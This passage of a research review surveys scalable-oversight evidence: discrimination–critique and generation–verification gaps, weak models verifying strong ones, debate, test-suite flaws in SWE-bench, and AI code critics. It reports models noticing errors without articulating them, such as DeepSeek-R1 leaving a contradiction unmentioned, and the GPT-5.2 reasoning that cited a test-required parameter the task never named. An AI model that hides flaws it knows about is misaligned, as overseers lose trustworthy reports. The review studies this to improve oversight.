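In this experiment, labelers looked for as many flaws as they could in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by the largest model. Those working alone found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. Those who saw critiques found at least one flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

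The increase could mean that the critiques persuaded labelers to accept flaws that weren't real. To test this, the researchers had labelers write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The labelers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the flaws reported without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those reported with critiques. The critiques therefore helped labelers find more real flaws, though some of the additional ones were minor.

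These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem for ordinary summaries. The people who wrote the misleading summaries tried to make the flaws hard to spot, and the researchers chose longer passages than those in the training data so that the critiques would have more effect. Even so, labelers who saw the critiques missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Random labeling mistakes shrink the measured gaps but should not change their sign. Saunders and colleagues report that two labelers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two answers was better. If their errors are independent and equally common, each labeler is right about 85% of the time. A perfect verifier would then have a measured win rate of about 68% instead of 75%.

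Systematic mistakes are more serious because they could favour discrimination over critiques. The discriminator was trained on labelers' verdicts, so it may miss the same flaws as the labelers who score the answers. A critique can point out a flaw that labelers usually miss, but if the labelers scoring the answer miss it too, rejecting that answer counts as a mistake. The discrimination–critique gap would then be positive partly because critiques identified flaws that the scorers missed.

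A further test avoids some of this problem because labelers wrote an honest and a misleading answer to the same question, so the researchers knew which was supposed to be worse. The largest model's discriminator picked the honest answer more often than a method that generated critiques and used the model's own estimate of how helpful they were. Generating more critiques improved that method, but its accuracy appeared to level off below the discriminator's. This supports a positive gap on summaries, although the test didn't include the human who would normally check the critiques.

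### Differences in training and scoring

Even with perfect labelers, the comparison would not isolate the effect of having an exact score. For summaries, all five models learned from the same examples. For the synthetic tasks, each model first trained on 100,000 problems with correct solutions, then on a second set made from its own answers. Larger models therefore learned to judge different, and probably subtler, mistakes than smaller ones. A trend across model sizes could reflect changes in training data as well as in ability.

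The second synthetic training set contained 50,000 critiques and 100,000 verdicts. The verdicts were all correct and were split evenly between right and wrong answers. The discriminators for summaries were trained on about a third as many verdicts, which came from labelers who could make mistakes, and most of the summaries were flawed. Labelers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest model's summaries and just under 70% of the best model's.

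Labelers graded flaws in summaries from minor to critical, whereas the program marked a synthetic critique as either valid or invalid. The models always gave their most likely critique of a synthetic answer, but there was some randomness in their critiques of summaries. Any of these differences could affect how discrimination compares with critique.

Saunders and colleagues still expect the discrimination–critique gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks. They suggest that a discriminator could use a labeler's writing style to predict a flaw, because that labeler's summaries often have one. Its advantage would then not come from information about a specific flaw that a critique could reveal. This can't happen on 3-SAT, but the gap there was still positive.

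OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes the result as a sign that models know about problems they "can't or don't articulate", and calls reducing the gap an important priority. In a later essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, calls the gap surprisingly small. He reports that his team later struggled to demonstrate it clearly on toy tasks or on a set of code examples made for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

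### Later evidence

The models in the study are more than four years old. They learned only by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning, and their discriminators gave a probability immediately instead of reasoning first. Many later verifiers, including those of Lu and colleagues, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which combines discrimination with something close to critique. Saunders and colleagues had already noted that writing a critique might help a model discriminate.

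The researchers also tested no code, and they acknowledged that people can evaluate the summaries fairly easily, usually within about ten minutes. Later work, including the measurements by Song and colleagues, covers many more tasks and newer models. But no known study fully repeats the 2022 design by measuring all three quantities on both judged and exactly scored tasks.

The closest follow-up is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), by a later OpenAI team. The team trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The team concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract what a model knows, and left the discrimination–critique gap to future work.

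This weakens the 2022 measurement's assumption that a discriminator's score is an upper limit on what the model can detect. The assumption fails if a discriminator can miss a bug that a critic from the same family of models describes. A small or negative discrimination–critique gap may then reflect a poor discriminator rather than a critic that reports every flaw it can detect.

Other studies cover parts of the design. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) compares models of different sizes and asks them to explain an answer's flaws before judging it, but scores only the final verdict. A model that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets full credit, so the score is closer to a measure of discrimination. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) also scores the explanation, using questions with known answers. The best models identified correct solutions about equally well but differed more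 in how well they described errors, so the two skills do not always go together, even where an answer key exists.

Two studies of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also found that the models sometimes noticed or recovered from errors without reporting them. In an example from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 noticed in its reasoning that a problem gave contradictory amounts of yarn, but did not point this out in its final answer. For *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, and the models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Neither result shows that the models were unable to describe the flaw, because their task was to solve the problem, whereas the 2022 models had to write a critique every time.

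## Mathematics, puzzles and factual questions scored against an answer key

Since the 2022 study, researchers have measured the gap on school mathematics, competition problems, puzzles and trivia, each time hiding the answer key from the verifier. All of these tasks have a key or an exact check, yet the gaps range from below zero to more than 20 points.

### School and competition mathematics

Song and colleagues tested seven families of open models: Llama-2 from 2023, and Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5 from 2024. They mainly used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Their mathematics questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

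The models verified their own answers in several ways. In multiple-choice verification, the model writes no reasoning, and an answer's score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In written scoring, the model reasons about the answer and then marks it from 1 to 10 or judges it right or wrong. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go through to the next round.

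The table gives the results for Qwen-2 on GSM8K when the filter kept answers that scored at least 8 out of 10.

| Qwen-2 model (parameters) | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap rises with model size, while the gap itself rises and then falls. Song and colleagues found the same contrast in other families and on MATH. They conjecture that, with a suitable verification method, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the base model) adds about the same number of percentage points to the relative gap, though that number differs between families.

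Part of this rise comes from dividing by the room for improvement, since a gap of 2 points is 2.7% of that room when accuracy is 26%, but 11% when accuracy is 82%. The larger model removes a bigger share of its errors, but verification doesn't necessarily add more correct answers as models grow.

The trend also depends on how the model verifies. With multiple-choice verification that kept roughly the top fifth of answers, the relative gap on GSM8K was 15.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, −15.5% for the 14-billion model and 18.7% for the 72-billion model. The gap was steadier with written scoring, but the 7-billion model still had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion one (5.5% against 6.9%).

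Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves by self-verification. They report that three such models have no positive gap under nearly all methods. But in their GSM8K figures, two of the three, the smallest Qwen-2 and Llama-2 models, have small positive gaps under most methods.

When Song and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on instruction-tuned models, the trend disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It remained for Llama-2, but that family has only three sizes. The researchers had expected noisier results, partly because the training of some recent models already includes a round of self-improvement.

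They also reported results at the filtering thresholds that worked best. Finding those thresholds requires the answer key, so the figures may be somewhat higher than a verifier could achieve on questions without known answers.

### Sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues tested models on 288 Sudoku puzzles, each with a 4×4 grid and a single solution. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them on an average attempt. Filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised that to 25.8%. This 17-point gap was by far the largest for any base model in the study checking its own answers. The three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps within 0.1 points of zero.

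Size alone didn't produce a gap. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters gained 5.5 points, but Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of the same size each lost almost a point. The result isn't explained by how rarely these models solved a puzzle. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of being right, 128 attempts would include at least one correct grid 72% of the time, so a perfect verifier would often have one to find.

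Song and colleagues suggest that most models failed to pick out correct Sudoku solutions because their pre-training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku. This would explain why smaller models had a gap on school mathematics but not on Sudoku, even though checking saves more work on Sudoku. They call their explanation post hoc, and they didn't test it.

For trivia, Song and colleagues used 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, and their gaps ranged from −0.06 to 0.79 points. No model in any family gained as much as one point, and one Llama-2 model lost 2.3 points. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model that lacks a fact can neither supply nor recognise it.

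The trivia experiment used only multiple-choice verification, which was the less stable method on GSM8K. It also counted an answer as right only if it was on a list of accepted answers, so a verifier that accepted a correct answer worded differently was marked as mistaken. Both features could hide a small gap, though probably not one as large as the gap on Sudoku.

### Self-training uses up the gap

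A model that can filter its own answers can also learn from the ones it keeps. Song and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, a model answered questions, judged its answers and trained on the ones it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. With multiple-choice verification, which they tried on the 7-billion model, the gap fell that far in one round.

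The training made answers more accurate but less varied. Song and colleagues measured the share of questions for which at least one of k answers was right. Over the rounds, this share rose for small k but fell for large k, so by the end the model always failed some questions it had occasionally answered correctly before. They suggest that the verifier accepted some wrong answers and training then made those answers more common.

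Two further runs support this explanation. The variety of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers did not decline when the researchers filtered them with the answer key. It did decline when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier, because a stronger verifier still accepts some wrong answers.

Accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of this process. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap between producing and checking answers could explain. The extra gain came from learning to put the final answer in the format that the scoring program required.

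Self-training may also make the gap small by building the verifier's knowledge into the generator. Measuring one model at one stage of training isn't enough to distinguish this from a weak verifier.

### Stronger verifiers and stronger generators

When each model checks its own answers, switching models changes both the generator and the verifier, so the results can't show which one causes a trend. Song and colleagues therefore had models of different sizes check one another's answers. The table gives the gap, in points, on GSM8K for Qwen-2 models using written scoring.

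| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

(For the 72-billion model checking itself, the paper gives 2.1 points in one place and 2.3 in another.)

The gap grows with the verifier's size for every generator. If the verifier stays the same, the gap shrinks as the generator gets larger, with one small exception. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable because a better generator leaves less room for improvement. But the larger model's errors also seem harder to detect, since the 72-billion-parameter verifier achieved 29% of the possible improvement when checking the smallest generator's answers and only about 12% when checking its own.

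The bottom row most resembles oversight, where a weaker supervisor checks a stronger system. The 7-billion-parameter model improved the 72-billion-parameter model's answers by one point, and the smallest model made them worse.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined why answers from strong generators are hard to check. They used 14 open models released in 2024 and 2025, along with GPT-4o from 2024, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. They measured how often a verifier accepts right answers separately from how often it rejects wrong ones.

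Verifiers accepted right answers at about the same rate however strong the generator was, but they rejected far fewer wrong answers from stronger generators. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, it was limited to problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

The effect on the gap can be calculated. Let p be the generator's accuracy, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then, for a single prompt:

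gap = p·a / [ p·a + (1 − p)·w ] − p

Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers. If the verifier rejects 68% of wrong answers, w is 0.32 and the gap is 21.7 points. If it rejects only 17%, w is 0.83 and the gap is 3.2 points. Since the generator is equally accurate in both cases, the difference comes from how easy its mistakes are to detect.

Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a tidy solution with a wrong result. When another model classified the errors, it found fewer surface errors from stronger generators.

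Verifiers were more likely to reject right answers on harder problems, while their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear pattern with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard set of problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution in 39% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. A verifier that works this way benefits little from being given an answer, which fits the theoretical doubt about whether a final number is easier to check than to find.

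A better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the two rates levelled off at around 65% as verifiers improved, compared with 50% for guessing, and GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B. The two verifiers also gave similar gains when the generator was strong, mainly because neither helped much.

Weak generators, by contrast, can nearly catch up with stronger ones. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but only by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This is useful for saving computation, but GPT-4o was the strongest model involved, and oversight needs methods that work when the verifier is not the strongest model.

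Earlier research had tried to help weak verifiers by having stronger models argue to them. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on tasks that included question answering, mathematics and code. A weaker model acted as the judge and chose between two answers. In a consultancy, one stronger model argued for one of the answers and the judge questioned that model. In a debate, two stronger models argued for opposite answers.

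Judges chose correctly more often after debates than after consultancies. But Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. On questions about an article, judges were also less accurate after a debate than when they could read the article themselves. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in consultancy experiments made many errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

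These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and measured how accurately the judge chose between a right and a wrong answer. That accuracy isn't a generation–verification gap, because it doesn't show how much the judge would improve the stronger model's usual answers.

### Reasoning models and self-verification

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models from 2025. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason at length before answering, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. They gained somewhat more from checking other models in the same family and most from checking models in different families. The self-checking result runs against Song and colleagues' trend, which suggests that larger models should benefit more from checking their own work, at least relative to the errors they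 make.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models already check their work while answering. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, a separate round of checking would add little, just as it adds little after a few rounds of self-training.

This is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing four families that differ in many other ways. Writing "let me check" also doesn't show that the model found any mistakes. A more direct test would stop a reasoning model from checking its work while it answers, then measure whether a separate check recovers the lost accuracy.

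Lu and colleagues also give evidence for a less favourable explanation, which is that models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, post-trained models were better at solving problems than base models but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Across pairs of different models, a verifier accepted more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions resembled the solver's.

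Similarity between the verifier and the generator may explain part of the drop that Zhou and colleagues report. Qwen2.5-72B is related to Qwen3-32B but not to Llama-3.1-8B, so the two generators differ in family as well as strength. However, Zhou and colleagues saw the same overall pattern with nearly all of their verifiers, including unrelated ones.

Using a verifier from another company doesn't make its errors independent of the generator's. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 (2026) and Gemini 3 Flash about the scores of basketball games, both models accepted the same false score 17% of the time, 2.3 times as often as if their errors were independent.

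Newer models can also err by being too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models, including the 2026 models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on writing programs to check solutions to agents' tasks. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also found that recent models' main error when judging proofs was rejecting correct work.

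Neither benchmark measures a gap, and a strict verifier can still produce a large one. If a generator is right 60% of the time, a verifier that accepts half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers to 88%. However, the generator has to produce more answers before the verifier accepts one.

### Two clusters of tasks

Lu and colleagues also compared tasks. When they plotted verifiers' accuracy against solvers' accuracy, their nine benchmarks fell into two groups:

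- **Larger gains from verification:** Sudoku, 3-SAT, GSM8K and AIME, a competition for high-school students.
- **Smaller gains:** matrix multiplication, commonsense questions, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and exam questions in science and social science (both from a benchmark called MMLU).

They explain the split much as the theoretical arguments do. Solutions to Sudoku and 3-SAT are quick to check, while checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. They group matrix multiplication with the factual tasks because they consider checking a product no quicker than computing it, which is close to true only for small matrices.

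The grouping agrees with Song and colleagues' results on trivia and on the largest models' Sudoku gaps. But it came from looking at the results for only nine benchmarks, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a general classification. AIME also complicates the grouping because some models may have been trained on similar problems.

The multiple-choice format of the commonsense, GPQA and MMLU questions may also matter. To decide whether option B is right, a verifier usually has to compare it with the other options, which is almost the same as answering the question. Leike and colleagues made a similar exception for yes-or-no questions in 2018. The four tasks with larger gains aren't normally multiple-choice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of needing knowledge from the effect of the format.

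The difficulty of solving the tasks also doesn't predict the results for these groups on its own. Models verified answers more accurately on tasks they solved more often, but they didn't gain more from self-verification on those tasks. A verifier can be very accurate on an easy task because almost every answer it checks is right.

### Facts that models recognise before they can recall them

The results on trivia and the lower gains on knowledge questions suggest that factual tasks have little or no gap. Davidson and colleagues found a large difference between recognising and recalling facts, but only for facts that a model had been exposed to a limited number of times.

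The researchers invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They then trained eight open models on these sentences, using models from the Llama 3.2, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, released in 2024 and 2025. After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to supply the missing half of each fact and, separately, to say whether a proposed answer was right. The proposed answers included false ones, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%.

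In every model, recognition improved before recall. For a time, models could tell true answers from false ones well above chance but almost never produced the true answer. With more training, recall usually caught up and the gap closed, though some of it remained throughout training in the smaller Phi-4 model. The error in predicting the next word, which is the usual measure of training progress, did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

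The difference between recall and recognition could also reopen when the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off. A model may therefore recognise a fact it cannot recall because it is still learning it or because it has partly forgotten it.

Models recognized correct answers less reliably when facts changed. After training on sentences that replaced an old answer with a new one, they produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. The training sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong. Such a model can't filter out outdated answers as a verifier, even though it no longer generates them.

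To see whether models in public use behave the same way, Davidson and colleagues tested the GPT-5.4 family, from 2026, and the Gemini 3 family, from 2025 and 2026. They couldn't control these models' training data, so they compared events that get different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers. The events dated from 2002 to 2024, and later ones probably had more coverage online.

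The results followed the same order as the training experiments. For the events with the least coverage, models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise it but not recall it, and with still more they could do both. Models never reliably recalled lottery numbers. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

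Longer reasoning made almost no difference to recall. In the GPT-5.4 family, it made models more likely to accept any proposed answer, true or false. Reasoning can help with a mathematics problem because the model can work out something new, but it can't recover a date or a score that the model never learned.

Davidson and colleagues overstate some of the differences between recognition and recall because they subtract recall from recognition without allowing for guessing. A model that knows nothing would recall 0% of scores and recognise 50% by guessing, an apparent difference of 50 points. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, recalled almost none of the answers and judged only 39% of the proposed ones correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet it has the largest difference of any model in the main comparison. The finding that smaller models have larger differences is therefore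 partly a result of how the differences are calculated.

### How both results on facts can hold

Davidson and colleagues think the earlier study found no gap because its models had seen the relevant facts often enough to recall them as well as they recognised them. That can explain the questions the models answered reliably, but even the best Qwen-2 model got more than half of the questions wrong. The explanation covers those only if the models had seen the relevant facts too rarely to recognise them, and if very few of the 3,610 questions depended on facts that the models could recognise but not recall.

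A simpler explanation is that the two experiments were designed differently. Davidson and colleagues showed each model a correct answer and tested whether the model would accept it, while Song and colleagues had each model choose among answers it had produced itself. Suppose a model recognises a fact 80% of the time but never recalls it. The first experiment will show a large advantage for recognition over recall. In the second, all 128 of the model's answers will be wrong, so filtering can't improve accuracy and the gap will be exactly zero.

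The same holds for a fact the model always recalls, so only facts it recalls some of the time can contribute to the gap.

Even for those facts, a model's own mistakes may be unusually hard for it to reject. Filtering would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about NBA games from 50% to 87% if it judged its own answers as well as it judged the proposed ones. But Davidson and colleagues made the wrong proposed scores by changing the right ones at random. The model already assigns a relatively high probability to the wrong scores it produces itself, so it will probably accept them more often.

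In their test on song rankings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were also worse at rejecting a wrong answer when the song had held the given chart position in a neighbouring week than when it was picked at random from the top ten. A verifier's accuracy therefore depends on which wrong answers it checks, and the researchers did not test how well these models could filter out their own wrong answers.

A supervisor who gets candidate answers from a search engine or another model may be able to recognize correct ones in a way that a model can't when checking its own answers. However, Lu and colleagues found smaller gains from verification on knowledge questions than on mathematics, even when the verifier and the solver came from different model families.

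An answer key does not guarantee a gap between producing and checking answers. Natural Questions and GSM8K both have answer keys, but self-verification noticeably raised accuracy only on GSM8K.

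## Code and proofs, where automatic checks cover part of correctness

Only the experimenter had the answers to the mathematics and trivia questions that Song and colleagues used. In programming and formal mathematics, the verifier can often run an automatic check itself. How much that check establishes varies between code and mathematics, and within each.

### What a test suite establishes

A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program that passes gives the right output on those inputs but may fail on others. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and every list in the tests contains a positive number. A program that starts with 0 as its answer and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number will pass. Given the list −5, −2, it will return 0 instead of −2.

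A test suite can also reject a correct program. If a task asks for the names in a file without specifying their order, a test that expects alphabetical order will fail a program that returns them in any other order.

Majumdar classes code with a complete specification as fully verifiable, like a formal proof, and code with an ambiguous specification as verifiable only once someone clarifies the specification. But the classification treats all programs that pass the test suite as equivalent, so it doesn't account for either kind of error.

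### Repeated sampling

With a good test suite, a model that rarely solves a problem can still produce a usable answer. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, 250 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one solution, and running the tests will identify it.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it produced at least one solution that passed the tests for 56% of the issues. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

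Without an automatic check, extra attempts soon helped little. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy when choosing by majority vote or with a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't find a rare right answer because it picks the most common answer. A reward model could in principle, by recognizing sound reasoning. The researchers read 105 of the model's correct answers to school word problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them.

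Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select programs and to score them, so their 56% would include any wrong programs that the tests accept. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs with the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, then scored the programs with much larger test suites for the same tasks.

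The result follows from the earlier formula for the gap, with p now the share of a model's programs that are right, and a and w the shares of right and wrong programs that pass. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, the chance that this program is right is the formula's first term:

p·a / [ p·a + (1 − p)·w ]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts raise the chance that some program will pass, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

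Passing the same tests is also weaker evidence that a program is correct when a weaker model wrote it. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. If 60% of a model's programs are correct, more than 99% of the programs that pass are correct. If only 1% of its programs are correct, about half of the programs that pass are correct.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. Even with unlimited attempts, many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their programs that passed the tests were wrong. The researchers speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. They may be right, but the arithmetic above produces some of the difference even if every model's mistakes are equally easy to catch.

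They also penalized wrong programs. If a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, submitting a passing program raises the expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4, that is 80%. Problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a passing program for a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts was therefore often below ten, even when computation carried no penalty, and for some weak models it was zero.

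The models in both studies are more than two years old, and newer ones solve far more issues on the first attempt. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that engineers screened for quality, reached 80.9% by early 2026. At that level, a large share of the remaining failures may come from the tests rather than the models.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated that possibility. Each SWE-bench Verified task gives a model the text of an issue and the project's code. Some of the hidden tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, while others check that the rest of the project still works.

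At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test, for example, imports a function called get_annotation, so a program that fixes the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked extra behaviour that the description left out. In one case, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

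OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Problems reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
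| Problems judged flawed | About 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher; 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% figure comes from problems that a strong model found difficult, so it overstates the share of flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified. But 82 flawed problems are already 16% of the whole set, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated. A separate audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found 15–24% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

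Stroebl and colleagues considered wrongful rejections the less serious error, because a model can keep trying until a correct program passes. They noted that retrying would not help if a test suite rejected every correct program, but they did not know whether that happened in practice. The audits show that it nearly does. If the tests require a function name that the task never mentions, a thousand correct programs may all fail.

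A model can still pass such a test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not, along with the software version that introduced it. For tasks like this, the tests partly measure what a model remembers.

Reviewing the problems a model fails mostly uncovers correct answers that the checks rejected, while wrong answers that the checks accepted are more common among the problems it appears to solve. In SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged low test coverage to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Even the higher figure includes only the weaknesses that reviewers noticed.

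### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives more direct evidence on wrongful acceptances. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) to review code that AI agents had written. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

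METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-generated contributions that passed the automated tests. Maintainers also reject some contributions from people, so METR used human-written code as a baseline and adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejection rate between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

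The gap could be considerably smaller when success is judged by maintainers instead of tests. Suppose 60% of a model's contributions pass the tests, and maintainers would accept half of those and none of the rest. Keeping only the contributions that pass raises the success rate from 60% to 100% if success means passing the tests, but from 30% to 50% if it means being accepted by maintainers. The gap is then 20 points instead of 40.

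daily.dev's summary of *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* lists several reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the main problem. Better tests could catch some cases of the last two. Code quality is harder to test because it includes whether other programmers can understand and extend the code, so writing code is partly an open-ended task even when there is a test suite.

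Stroebl and colleagues found that incorrect programs that passed the original tests followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did. If this holds more widely, a judge of code quality could indirectly help find errors that tests miss.

METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what models can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to revise their work after a maintainer's comments. The maintainers' judgments are also a small sample of professional opinion.

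In response to its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI cites GDPval, a benchmark in which trained reviewers grade work as a whole, as an example of an expensive approach that is becoming more necessary.

### Critiques of code

When tests are missing or inadequate, somebody has to read the code. McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to help by writing critiques of programs. Their main difficulty was that people, who also miss bugs, would have to judge those critiques.

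Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each bug. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the known bug, missed other serious problems, or reported bugs that weren't there. Raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of the inserted bug, which served as a partial answer key.

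CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the programs, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the programming libraries. McAleese and colleagues add that some other people could surely beat the models.

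On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. These bugs were easier for people to find, since a contractor had already caught each one. The inserted bugs were harder than usual, because contractors had looked for bugs that an earlier critic would sometimes miss. The model's advantage on an ordinary mix of programs could fall between the results for these two sets of bugs or outside that range.

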